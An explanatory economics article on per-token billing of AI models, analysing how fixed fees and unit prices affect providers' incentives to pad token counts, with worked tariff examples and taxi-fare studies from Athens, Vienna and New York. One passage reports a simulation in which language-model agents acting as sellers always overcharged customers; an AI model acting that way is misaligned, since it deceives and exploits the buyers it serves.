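# Two-part tariffs and padded token counts: does per-token billing of AI reward overstated usage, and does a fixed fee reduce it?

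## How is AI use metered and billed?

When one company's software calls another company's AI language model over the internet, the seller usually charges per token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. The bill is the number of tokens multiplied by a published price. The seller normally counts the tokens, and its model and settings largely determine how many an answer takes. A taxi driver has similar control over the fare when he picks the route and runs the meter for a passenger who doesn't know the city. Economists have studied how much sellers in this position pad their bills by charging for more than the buyer's task needs. One possible remedy is a two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee with a price for each metered unit. Whether the fixed fee would help with AI services depends a good deal on what the meter counts, who runs it and what the buyer can check.

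### Tokens

A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. This is only approximate, because different models use different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, and these give different counts for the same sentence. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found token counts for the same text differed by up to fifteen times between languages. It also notes that the computing needed per token varies with the model's design, the length of the text already being processed, and the number of other requests the machine is handling at the same time.

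Sellers charge different prices for different types of token. Input tokens are everything the buyer's software sends to the model, including instructions, documents and, on later turns, the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model generates, and they cost about five times as much as input tokens at the largest developers' current list prices. Cached tokens are input that the provider has kept from an earlier request and charges for at a steep discount when it reuses them. Reasoning tokens are output that the model generates while working towards an answer, and providers generally charge the output price for them.

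Buyers seldom get to read the reasoning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, returns a summary of it or nothing, depending on a setting, and charges for the full hidden text either way. A sample usage report in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 348 output tokens, of which 312 are reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured much higher proportions in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, with between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token across four OpenAI models. OpenAI warns that a request can reach its length limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the buyer pays for input and reasoning but receives no visible answer.

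### A worked bill

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a worked example at late November 2026 prices. A one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 takes 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them from the cache, and produces 15,000 output tokens.

| Item | Quantity | Price | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 10,000 tokens | $4 per million | $0.040 |
| Cached input | 40,000 tokens | $0.20 per million | $0.008 |
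| Output, including reasoning | 15,000 tokens | $20 per million | $0.300 |
| Running time | 1 hour | $0.08 per hour | $0.080 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.428** |

The charge for running time applies to agents Anthropic hosts. A developer who called the model directly would pay $0.348 for the same tokens, 86% of it for output. If nine-tenths of the output were reasoning, as in the usage report above, $0.27 of the bill would be for text the customer never saw in full. Each additional 1,000 output tokens would add two cents.

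Providers can also charge for things other than tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches. OpenAI charges the same and bills some voice services by the minute, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. On that list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### The tariffs in use

A two-part tariff has a simple formula. If F is the fixed fee, p the price per unit and q the metered quantity, the bill is

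B = F + p × q.

With pure per-token billing, the fixed fee F is zero. Developers usually pay this way for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Alex Smolin, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), describes the pattern in TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026) as a straight price per token, with no subscription fee, volume discount or bundled allowance. That description fits list prices, but large customers can negotiate, and Anthropic agrees volume discounts case by case.

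A monthly subscription with limits is close to the reverse, since F is positive and p is zero until the subscriber reaches the limit. In the United States, Anthropic's Claude Pro plan costs $20 a month. Its Max plan costs $100 a month and has five times the Pro plan's limits, both per five hours and per week. Within the limits, a longer answer costs the subscriber no extra money, but it uses up the allowance sooner, which is one source of disputes over what a subscription includes.

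Many sellers now combine a subscription with metered overage. The subscriber pays F, gets an allowance A, and pays per unit only beyond it:

B = F + p × max(0, q − A).

Economists often call this a three-part tariff, because the allowance adds a third part. Subscribers who hit a limit can keep using Claude at standard API rates. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot moved to a similar arrangement on 1 June 2026. It had previously counted requests, but every plan now includes a monthly allotment of credits, which GitHub deducts at the listed API rate for each model's tokens. Paying subscribers who run out can buy more (GitHub 2026). The cheapest paid plan for individuals costs $10 a month and a credit is worth one cent, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert.

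A strict two-part tariff, which combines a fee with a charge for every token from the first, is harder to find on public price lists, but at least one exists. Anthropic's plan table gives Pro subscribers access to its Fable models only through usage credits. A Pro subscriber who wants Fable therefore pays $20 a month plus the ordinary API price for every Fable token. The fee buys access to Fable and the rest of the Pro plan but doesn't change the per-token price. Under a minimum-spend plan, another form that TSE describes, the customer commits to spending a certain sum each month in return for a lower price per token.

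Prepaid credits mostly change when the buyer pays. If a developer buys $100 of credit and spends it at the listed token prices, F is still zero and the tariff is still per-token. Credits that expire each month are closer to a subscription with an allowance. China's three mobile operators sell monthly token bundles that also resemble such a subscription, and Aun and colleagues compare them to mobile data plans. Credits can also make the price per token hard to work out. In 2025 the agent company Manus sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks, and Sun and colleagues observed that users of such plans could rarely tell what a task had cost.

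Under per-task pricing, the metered unit is the task rather than the token. According to its *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, the customer-support vendor eesel sells 500 credits for $299 a month and takes one credit for each ticket or chat. A ticket therefore costs about 60 cents however many tokens it uses, and the vendor bears the cost of a long answer. Usage is still metered by the ticket, so somebody has to decide where one ticket ends and the next begins.

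### Who holds the meter

The company that bills a customer for AI use is not always the one that counts the tokens. When a developer buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, the company that made the model also runs it, counts the tokens and sends the bill. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages in its own cloud, the cloud company publishes the prices and sends the invoice. It also operates the service, so it is the one in a position to count the tokens. Customers also pay for Claude Platform on AWS through Amazon, but there Anthropic counts and prices the tokens. Anthropic converts the dollar amount into "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each and reports the number of units to Amazon every hour. Amazon's bill shows all of this usage on a single line, but the customer can look up a breakdown in Anthropic's console.

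Resellers such as OpenRouter, Quora's Poe and GitHub Copilot sell access to other companies' models. OpenRouter offers models from many providers through one interface and charges for reasoning tokens as output. Application and agent vendors are further down the supply chain. An agent is software in which a model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner. The vendor writes the standing instructions, picks the model and sets the rules for how often the software calls it. If the vendor bills by token or by credit, these choices directly affect the quantity billed.

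How much a buyer can verify depends on the type of token. Buyers can use a public tokenizer to count the tokens in plain input text before sending it, and in visible output after receiving it. OpenAI also offers a service that returns the exact input count for a full request, including images and tools, though this is the seller's own count. For hidden reasoning, the buyer gets only a total. A customer using an agent may not know how many calls the software made.

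*Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a request for "hello world" whose answer came to 4 tokens by the user's own count. OpenAI's usage report listed 214 output tokens, 192 of them reasoning, which leaves 18 that were neither reasoning nor visible text. These were probably formatting tokens, which mark off the parts of a message. OpenAI states that some models generate them and that usage reports do not necessarily itemize them. A gap between the visible text and the reported count is therefore not evidence of padding by itself, but the user could not have confirmed from outside OpenAI that the extra tokens were for formatting.

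Buyers have some control over the total. Anthropic's API lets them set a maximum number of output tokens, including reasoning, and the model never exceeds it. An "effort" setting influences how much reasoning the model does, but Anthropic describes it as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a token count. The maximum applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit how many tokens an agent uses over a task with fifty requests.

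### Four ways a count can rise

Sun and colleagues gave an early statement of the problem in May 2025. They divided what they called quantity inflation into token inflation and call inflation. In simplified notation, let T and C be the true numbers of tokens and calls, T′ and C′ the numbers that the provider reports, and t and c the charges for one token and one call. The provider's extra profit from overstating the quantities is then

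(T′ − T) × t + (C′ − C) × c.

The full formula also covers cases where the provider substitutes a cheaper model or tool for the one the buyer paid for. This is a form of skimping because it raises profit by cutting quality, and it can happen without changing the token count.

**Units never produced.** The provider reports more tokens than the model generated and changes nothing else. Sun and colleagues call this naive inflation, and their formula fits this case best. In economic terms, it is over-reporting.

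A new tokenizer can raise the token count of the same text. Anthropic discloses that its Claude 4.7 and later models produce approximately 30% more tokens for the same text than its earlier ones. Text that came to 15,000 tokens under the old tokenizer would come to about 19,500 under the new one, and at $20 per million tokens the charge would rise from $0.30 to $0.39. A change that the developer announces, and may offset with a lower price, isn't padding, but it does make per-token prices a poor guide for comparing models. A provider would be over-reporting if it reported the text as split into more tokens than the model generated, because the additional tokens would never have existed.

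**Real but needless tokens** are ones the model does generate but that add too little to the answer to be worth their cost. Sun and colleagues' examples of this "adaptive inflation" include duplicated steps, off-topic search results and filler. A provider could also add a hidden instruction to reason in as many steps as possible. Sun and colleagues group these cases with a reported count above the true one. That seems wrong if the formula is read literally, because the provider has counted correctly, so T′ equals T and the formula gives zero. The formula has no term for the number of tokens the task needed, and nobody observes that number directly.

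**Extra model or tool calls.** An agent can split a job into needlessly small pieces, ask the same question twice, pass wordy messages between its component models or run irrelevant searches. A vendor can also over-report usage by listing calls that never took place. A real call adds more to the bill than the output it generates, because it may send the earlier conversation and the tool descriptions again as input. For instance, declaring Anthropic's browser tool adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request, or 2.6 cents at the uncached Opus 5.5 price.

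A difficult proof or an obscure software fault may call for tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, so a long answer isn't suspect in itself. Some buyers choose to pay for more by using OpenAI's "pro" mode, which does extra model work on hard problems and charges for all of it. Tokens count as over-generation if they were worth less to the buyer than they cost, which can't be judged from length alone. Counts also vary between runs of an identical request. When Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict how many reasoning tokens the model DeepSeek-R1 had used, the predictions came within 25% of the true figure less than 30% of the time on each of four sets of tasks.

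Billing errors can favour the buyer as easily as the seller. A software fault may, for example, count a request twice or apply the wrong model's price. On a single invoice, an error and deliberate over-reporting may look identical. Telling them apart requires a long run of invoices or access to the seller's logs.

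## Why does a per-unit charge reward padding, and what does a fixed fee change?

To work out what a seller gains from padding, it is enough to know the tariff and the cost of a token. Take the two-part bill F + p × q again, and let c be the marginal cost, which is what the seller spends to produce one more token. Suppose a task needs n tokens. The model generates e tokens more than that, and the seller then adds r tokens to the count that the model never produced. The buyer pays for all n + e + r of them, but the seller bears the cost of only n + e. The seller's profit is therefore

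F + p × (n + e + r) − c × (n + e).

Each over-generated token raises profit by p − c, the price minus the marginal cost, so over-generation is profitable whenever p > c. Each over-reported token raises profit by the full price p, so over-reporting is profitable whenever p > 0. The buyer owes the fixed fee F regardless of the reported token count, so the fee can't make an extra token more or less profitable.

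Recent work on AI pricing contains the same result. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) says that a two-part tariff "adds a fee F orthogonal to the usage margin", meaning that the fee does not change the price of one more unit. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) include a base charge in their metered bill, but the charge cancels out when they compare a long computation with a short one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that charging by the token gives providers a financial incentive to misreport the count.

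*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) makes a similar calculation for taxis in Athens, where passengers paid a fixed fee of €1.16 plus €0.66 per kilometre in the daytime. At 40 kilometres an hour, a minute's detour brought in about €0.44 and used about €0.07 of fuel, so the driver gained €0.37. Neither the €1.16 fee nor the roughly €35 that drivers paid to lease a car for a shift affects this gain, because both are the same on either route.

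Over-reporting is always worth c more per token than over-generation, because the seller skips the work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, illustrate this with a garage whose customer can't see the repair and pays only if the car runs afterwards. A dishonest garage would do the minor repair and bill for a major one, since doing the major repair would only add to its costs. If the customer asks for the replaced parts, billing for work not done becomes harder, and the garage would instead cheat by replacing parts that were fine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that overtreatment, their term for over-generation, is an issue only where overcharging isn't feasible. This seems to fit Vienna's taxis, where Bindra and Pearce (2022), in *The effect of priming on fraud*, found heavy overcharging but no detours on average.

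The garage argument leaves out differences in the risk of being caught. Needless tokens appear in the server logs because the model did generate them, but billing for invented tokens creates a mismatch between the logs and the bill that an auditor or a disgruntled employee could find. A cautious provider might therefore prefer to generate needless tokens, despite the lower margin.

The two kinds of padding also differ in the harm they do to society. Over-generation wastes computing from the start, while over-reporting only moves money from buyer to seller, at least at first. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that over-reporting does harm in the long run if high bills lead people to put off repairs they need.

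### A worked example

Suppose a customer sends 1,000 jobs a month and each needs 10,000 tokens, for a total of 10 million. If a million tokens cost the provider $4 to produce and sell for $10, the monthly bill is $100, the provider's cost is $40 and its profit is $60.

The provider can pad the count by a tenth in two ways. If the model generates a million needless tokens, the bill rises to $110 and the cost to $44, so profit rises by $6. If the provider instead reports a million tokens that the model never generated, the bill still rises to $110 but the cost stays at $40, so profit rises by $10. The table repeats the calculation for other tariffs and adds a column for a provider that generates a million fewer tokens than the jobs need.

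| Tariff | Honest bill | Honest profit | Over-generate 1 million | Over-report 1 million | Generate 1 million too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, $10 per million | $100 | $60 | +$6 | +$10 | −$6 |
| $20 fee, $10 per million | $120 | $80 | +$6 | +$10 | −$6 |
| $30 fee, $7 per million | $100 | $60 | +$3 | +$7 | −$3 |
| $60 fee, $4 per million | $100 | $60 | $0 | +$4 | $0 |
| $80 fee, $2 per million | $100 | $60 | −$2 | +$2 | +$2 |
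| $100 fee, tokens free | $100 | $60 | −$4 | $0 | +$4 |

Adding a $20 fee without lowering the per-token price raises the customer's bill but doesn't change the gain from padding. Anthropic's Pro plan, with Fable tokens at the full API price, is a tariff of this kind. In the remaining rows, the customer's bill for an honest token count stays at $100, so each $10 moved into the fee lowers the price per million tokens by $1. The reward for padding falls because of this lower price.

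With a $60 fee, the per-token price equals the marginal cost of $4 per million tokens, so the provider no longer gains by generating needless tokens. It still gains $4 for every million tokens it bills for but never generated. Only a per-token price of zero removes that gain, but the provider then saves $4 for every million tokens it doesn't generate. The tokens it cuts might include reasoning the job needed as well as waste.

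Cutting a token gains the provider c − p, its cost minus its price, so skimping is profitable whenever the price is below cost. No per-token price can therefore remove the reward for over-reporting without also rewarding skimping. Whoever sets the price has to choose which of the two to prevent by other means.

The equal-revenue rows also depend on the customer's size. A customer with 100 jobs a month would pay $10 under the original tariff but $64 with the $60 fee. A provider that wants to lower the price per token for everybody has to charge customers different fees or accept that small customers will leave.

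### What two-part tariffs were meant to do

The standard starting point for two-part tariffs is Oi (1971), *A Disneyland Dilemma*, whose title refers to an amusement park that can charge for admission and for each ride. Hsu and Kiefer (2005), in *Perfect Price Discrimination is not So Perfect*, summarize the result that a monopolist makes the most profit by setting the unit price at marginal cost and the fee equal to the buyer's consumer surplus. That surplus is what the units are worth to the buyer minus what they cost at that price. If the customer in the example values the month's work at exactly $100, the surplus at $4 per million tokens is $60, which gives the tariff in the fourth row.

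The low unit price is meant to keep the customer from using too little. At $10 per million tokens, a 10,000-token job costs the customer 10 cents, so the customer won't send a job worth 7 cents, even though running it costs the provider only 4 cents. At $4 per million, the customer sends it. The provider makes its money from the fixed fee, so it doesn't need a margin on each token.

In this analysis the buyer decides how many units to buy, but with padding the seller at least partly decides. Setting p equal to c works in both cases, because buyers then use the tokens that are worth more than they cost, and sellers gain nothing by adding tokens that are worth less. But this applies only to units the seller actually delivers. A seller who bills for units that don't exist would still collect p for each one.

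Sellers may also profit from setting the unit price above or below marginal cost, because a single fee for all buyers can't match each buyer's surplus. Cassou and Hause (1999), in *Uniform Two-Part Tariffs and below Marginal Cost Prices*, studied a monopolist selling to two types of customer and found that a unit price below marginal cost was often the most profitable. A provider charging such a price would lose money on every needless token.

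Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, find that a monopolist selling AI models can do best with a menu of two-part tariffs, with higher markups for more intensive users. If providers price this way, they will gain most from over-generating for the customers who buy the most tokens. A later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, is closer to Oi, with optimal contracts that commit buyers to a budget, which they then spend on different types of token at marginal cost. Neither version covers padding. In both, either the buyer chooses how to use the tokens or the contract specifies it, and nobody inflates the count.

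Hsu and Kiefer dispute the textbook claim that Oi's tariff is efficient. In their small model economies, where the monopolist's profit goes back to its customers, the two-part tariff leads to too little output. This is a real objection to recommending such tariffs for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't change what one provider gains from one more token.

### What the buyer can check

The buyers in Oi's analysis know what they want, but a person who gives a reasoning model a difficult question often doesn't know how much work it needs, and may not know afterwards either. This makes the service a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer used one simple model to explain why earlier models of such markets had reached contradictory results.

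In the model, a customer has either a minor problem or a major one and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. Afterwards the customer can tell whether the problem is gone, but not whether the cheap treatment would have been enough. The seller posts a price for each treatment, diagnoses the problem, treats it and sends the bill. In the basic version, all customers are alike and can't go elsewhere after the diagnosis.

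The outcome depends mostly on two conditions, *verifiability* and *liability*. Verifiability means the seller can't charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one, which rules out over-reporting. Liability rules out skimping, because the seller can't provide the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one.

Suppose easy jobs need 10,000 tokens, which cost the provider 4 cents, and hard jobs need 30,000, which cost 12 cents. At $10 per million tokens, the provider charges 10 cents for a short answer and 30 cents for a long one. Its markup, or price minus cost, is 6 cents on the short answer and 18 cents on the long one. If buyers can verify how many tokens they received but not how many their job needed, the provider makes the most money by giving everyone the long answer.

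Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, with verifiability alone, the seller is honest only when the markup is the same on both treatments. A fee of 6 cents per job plus $4 per million tokens achieves this. The short answer now costs the buyer 10 cents and the long one 18 cents, and the provider makes 6 cents on each. If the long answer sold for only 16 cents, its markup would be 4 cents, and the provider would give everyone the short answer, including those with hard problems. The equal-markup rule therefore amounts to pricing tokens at marginal cost. Replacing the per-job fee with a monthly fee also satisfies the rule, since the markup on every job is then zero.

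Equal markups make the seller indifferent between the two treatments, and the model relies on the weak assumption that an indifferent seller does the right thing. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, report that experimental evidence goes against the prediction that equal markups solve the problem. Their own experiments support the explanation that sellers differ in how they weigh other people's payoffs against their own, which can decide what the customer gets when the seller earns the same either way. A company has other motives that could also affect the choice, such as wanting its answers to look thorough.

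With liability but no verifiability, the seller has to solve the problem but can bill for whichever treatment it likes. Customers expect it to bill for the more expensive treatment, so only the higher posted price matters to them. In the model, sellers charge one price for everything and do the cheapest work that solves the problem. If half the jobs in the token example were hard, competition would bring that price down to the average cost of 8 cents. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of health maintenance organizations, American medical providers that charge members a constant price.

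*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a market of this kind with language models as both sellers and customers. With liability in force, the sellers always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a preference against inequality. The customers still took part because their expected payoff was higher than if they stayed out, even at inflated prices.

If both conditions hold, over-generation is the only remaining problem, and the seller is honest as long as the markup on the long treatment is no higher than on the short one. If neither holds, the seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, and they stop buying if the cheap treatment isn't worth the price to them.

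| Conditions | Prices that keep the seller honest | Price per token |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability only | Equal markups | p = c |
| Liability only | One price for both treatments | p = 0 |
| Both | Markup on the long treatment no higher than on the short one | p from 0 to c |
| Neither | None | None |

AI services don't fit into a single row. Visible text is close to verifiable, but hidden reasoning isn't. Liability also applies only in part. A buyer can test software and refuse it if it fails, but code may work for a while before it breaks, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out about badly repaired items. Hidden reasoning sold with no guarantee of the result is closest to the last row, where neither a fixed fee nor any price per token is enough by itself.

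A provider can also charge nothing for additional tokens over part of the usage range. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) suggests that coarse service tiers might make revenue depend less on token counts that users can't verify. An extra thousand tokens adds nothing to the bill within a tier but can add a lot if it moves the customer into the next one, so the reward for padding is concentrated among customers just short of the next tier.

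### A fee for each job when capacity is full

Dulleck and Kerschbamer write that the fixed part of a taxi fare gives drivers a reason to serve many customers and so not to take longer routes than necessary. This seems to contradict the derivation above, by which the fixed part should make no difference.

Both statements can be true because a taxi can only carry one party at a time. A driver who spends ten minutes on a detour may miss the next passenger and the new fixed charge that passenger would have paid. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2018) models this formally. In the model, a driver keeps lengthening the detour until the extra fare no longer exceeds the expected penalty plus the expected earnings from the time used up. The current trip's base fare doesn't affect this decision, but the *next* trip's does, because it is part of the earnings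 the driver gives up. It matters more when another passenger is likely to be waiting.

The same can happen with computing. Suppose a provider's machines are full, it charges $0.06 per job plus $4 per million tokens, and 10,000 tokens cost it $0.04 to produce. Using its next 10,000 tokens of capacity to pad the current job brings in $0.04, which only covers the cost, while starting another customer's job with them brings in $0.10, for a profit of $0.06.

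When the price per token equals marginal cost, padding isn't profitable even without a job fee. The fee matters more when the price is higher. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and no fee, 10,000 tokens bring in $0.10 whether they pad an existing job or serve a new one, so a provider with full machines has no reason to prefer either. If it adds a $0.06 fee per job and keeps the token price the same, the new job brings in $0.16 and the padding still brings in $0.10. The fee therefore discourages over-generation when the machines are full.

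Most providers will be somewhere between full and idle. Let f be the fee per job, n the tokens a job needs, and φ the chance that the capacity used for padding would otherwise have gone to a paying job. The expected gain from one over-generated token is then

(1 − φ) × (p − c) − φ × f ÷ n.

When the machines are idle, φ is zero and the provider gains p − c on every needless token. When they are full, φ is one and the provider loses f ÷ n on every needless token, whatever the price. With a job fee of $0.06, and a price of $10 and a cost of $4 per million tokens, both p − c and f ÷ n come to $6 per million tokens, so padding pays as long as φ is below one half. A provider whose machines are full in the afternoon and idle at night would have a reason to pad only at night.

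Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a 1997 model by the economist Winand Emons that leads to a similar conclusion. Its experts have a fixed capacity, and one treatment uses more of it than the other. When demand exceeds capacity, prices that keep the experts honest must be higher for the treatment that uses more capacity. When there is spare capacity, both treatments must cost the same. This is a problem for taxis because one tariff has to cover both situations. Off-peak, a driver's time has almost no other use, so Dulleck and Kerschbamer reason that a tariff that stays the same all day would need a metered charge of zero. Such a fixed price is practical only where trips are similar, as between a city and its airport.

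This restraint does not apply to over-reporting. Adding 10,000 invented tokens to a bill uses no machine time, so the provider turns no customers away. It collects p for each invented token and can still run the next job and collect the fee on that.

A monthly fee doesn't have the effect either. The subscriber has already paid the $60, so their next job brings in only the $0.04 for its tokens, the same as 10,000 tokens of padding. The fee would matter only if the saved capacity made room for a new subscriber. For a customer of the size in the example, that means saving 10 million tokens a month. A fee per job has a more immediate effect, but it gives the provider a reason to count one piece of work as several jobs.

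### The risk of losing the customer

So far the provider has faced no risk of being caught. In the driver model of Liu and colleagues, the penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss, which could be a fine, a lost tip, a refund or a bad rating. They assume that the penalty rises faster and faster as the detour gets longer, so a driver may take only a modest detour. An AI provider facing the same kind of risk might add 10% to its token counts but not double them.

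A lower price per token makes a given risk of being caught a stronger deterrent, because the provider gains less from each invented token. Suppose a provider caught over-reporting loses a customer who would have stayed another 24 months at an honest profit of $60 a month. Ignoring interest, the loss is $1,440. Inventing a million tokens this month earns $10 at the original price, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 0.7%. With the $60 fee and a price of $4 per million tokens, the same fraud earns $4, and a chance of about 0.3% is enough to deter it.

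The fee itself does not deter padding here, because the honest profit is $60 a month in both cases and the provider stands to lose the same amount whether it earns that profit through the fee or the meter. If the provider instead adds a $20 fee without lowering the price, and the customer stays, the honest profit rises to $80 a month and the loss from being caught rises to $1,920. The chance of detection needed to deter the fraud then falls from about 0.7% to about 0.5%. An added fee can therefore discourage padding a little by making the customer more valuable to keep, although the customer pays an extra $240 a year.

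The risk of losing fixed fees discourages padding only if the customer hasn't yet paid them. A customer who finds padding in the second month of a prepaid, non-refundable year can't recover the other ten months' fees by leaving. Monthly billing keeps more of the provider's income at risk.

It also depends on somebody discovering the padding. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that reputation and the wish to retain regular customers may keep sellers honest where verifiability and liability are both missing, but they also cite models in which concern for reputation makes matters worse. When the reasoning is hidden, a customer may use a service for years without learning anything about the count's accuracy.

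### Buyers who expect padding

Buyers may suspect padding without being able to prove it, and offer less. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers work out from the posted prices which treatment the seller will want to provide. If a monopolist's prices make overtreatment more profitable, she therefore has to charge less, and bears the cost of the waste herself. In the token example, with half the jobs hard, giving everyone a long answer raises the average cost per job from 8 cents to 12. Customers won't pay more for the longer answers, so the extra 4 cents come out of the seller's profit. She earns more with equal markups on short and long answers, because customers can then see that she has nothing to gain by cheating.

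This works only if customers know what each treatment costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. Buyers of AI services can see p on the price list, but without knowing c they can't tell whether $10 per million tokens leaves a large margin or none.

Customers who expect padding also don't remove the provider's incentive to pad once the price is agreed. Suppose the customer will pay at most $100 for the month's work and expects the count to be 10% too high. The customer then budgets for 11 million tokens and accepts no more than about $9.09 per million. If the provider over-generates as expected, it collects $100, spends $44 and makes $56, which is $4 less than an honest provider would make at $10 per million. If it over-reports instead, it makes $60, the same as the honest provider. But a provider that turned honest at the lower price would bill only $90.91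 and make $50.91, so it keeps padding because its customers have already allowed for it. To change this, it needs a lower price per token or some way to prove the count. A promise to stop wouldn't be enough, because billing an extra token would still be just as profitable.

Some buyers will take the token count at face value, and a provider can profit from them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also find that a seller with market power may offer unneeded treatment openly. When customers differ in how likely they are to have a major problem, a monopolist may post two tariffs. One offers honest treatment at a relatively high price, while the other always provides the major treatment at a bargain price and attracts the customers who will probably need it. A plan that ran a model at its highest reasoning setting on every request would resemble the second tariff, and some of its subscribers' easy questions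 would get more reasoning than they needed.

Being able to set the amount of reasoning protects a buyer better than making a lower offer. In *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026) model a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user can accept the default, change it or leave. More reasoning improves accuracy but costs more and takes longer. They prove that the default matters only if users value the convenience of not changing it. Otherwise, any user who buys gets the amount that is best for them. The provider can therefore over-generate only as much as users will tolerate to avoid changing the default.

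This requires users who know how much reasoning suits their task and a setting that strictly limits the model, which Anthropic's effort setting doesn't do. A hard limit caps over-reporting but doesn't prevent it. A buyer who allows 5,000 reasoning tokens and is billed for 5,000 still can't tell whether the model used 5,000 or 2,000.

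## What did tariffs do to detours and overcharging in taxis?

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on taxis. Many large cities use a two-part tariff, a few routes have a flat fare, and satellite tracking or trip records show how far the driver went. A detour corresponds to over-generation, because the passenger pays for miles that the driver really drove. An invented surcharge or a tampered meter corresponds to over-reporting.

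### Metered and flat fares in New York

Most of the New York data below come from 2013 and 2016, when a taxi there charged $2.50 on entry plus $0.50 for each fifth of a mile, or for each minute in traffic slower than 12 miles an hour. Trips between Manhattan and John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) had a flat fare of $52. A longer route earned the driver $2.50 for each extra mile on a metered trip from LaGuardia, but nothing extra on a flat-fare trip from JFK.

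*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang, 2020) compares the same drivers under both fares, using more than 430,000 trips to midtown Manhattan by 24,506 drivers in 2013. At both airports, drivers queue and take whichever passenger comes next, so they can't pick those who look easiest to fool.

| | LaGuardia (metered) | JFK (flat fare) |
|---|---|---|
| Average detour, share of trip distance | 5.6% | 1.5% |
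| Average detour, miles | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Trips with a detour of 10% or more | 32% | 8% |
| Trips with a detour of 30% or more | 8% | almost none |

LaGuardia trips with detours took longer than other trips to the same block at the same time, so the detours weren't saving passengers time. The JFK column gives a rough idea of how much apparent detouring has innocent causes, such as a wrong turn or a closed road. Subtracting it leaves about 4% of the distance to attribute to the metered fare. The difference between the two airports looks smaller in miles because JFK is farther out.

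Most of the padding came from a subset of drivers who did it consistently. Tang found a correlation of 0.76 between a driver's average LaGuardia detour in the first half of the year and in the second. The correlation between the same driver's LaGuardia and JFK detours was −0.02. Poor navigation doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a driver who gets lost should get lost on both routes. Many drivers did not pad, although all of them faced the same reward for it.

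In *Pricing Schemes and Seller Fraud*, Liu, Vergara-Cobos and Zhou (2019) compared the distance, duration and fare of trips by non-local passengers with those of similar trips by locals to see which passengers paid for detours. On metered trips, the gap was larger when the variable rate was higher and when the driver was less likely to find another passenger after the drop-off. The chance of finding another passenger also mattered more when the rate was higher. Flat-fare trips showed none of these patterns.

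This agrees well with the formula for a seller with limited capacity, in which padding pays more when the unit price is high and less when another job is waiting. The formula also includes the interaction, since a waiting job reduces the gain from padding more when the price is higher. New York's 2012 fare increase raised the charge for a fifth of a mile from $0.40 to $0.50, so the reward for a one-mile detour rose from $2.00 to $2.50.

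Nobody can observe the best route at the moment of a trip, so Liu and colleagues compared taxis with Uber cars. They matched taxi and Uber trips that started within 15 minutes of each other and had the same endpoints, down to the street and direction of traffic or the airport terminal. This gave them 90,431 pairs from the first half of 2016. With short trips within Manhattan as the baseline, taxis drove about 8% farther than Uber cars on metered airport routes. The 2018 version of the paper, which used a slightly different sample, found a difference of 7.4%, and one to two percentage points more when the passenger was probably from out of town. On the flat-fare JFK route, the difference was 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

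A 7.4% detour added about 0.7 miles, half a minute and $2.10, including a 20% tip, to a passenger's trip. The extra charges totaled $37,800 a day across the city.

### Is it the flat fare or the route?

JFK trips differ from LaGuardia trips in more than the fare. They averaged 18.7 miles in the matched sample, against 10.1 for the metered airport routes, and they may carry different passengers. A driver going from LaGuardia to Midtown can also choose among three usual crossings, and even the longest looks reasonable. If JFK offers fewer plausible alternatives, drivers would detour less from there under either kind of fare. None of these comparisons follows a single route as it changes from a metered fare to a flat one, which would be the cleanest test.

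The difference in length probably weakens this objection, because a longer trip normally gives a driver more room to add miles. Liu and colleagues also considered whether Uber drivers had better navigation. If so, taxi drivers should have done worst on unfamiliar roads. But they drove farther than Uber drivers on trips from LaGuardia to Manhattan, which they knew well, and not on trips to the outer boroughs. Avoiding tolls doesn't explain the extra distance either, since taxi drivers took toll roads more often than Uber drivers did.

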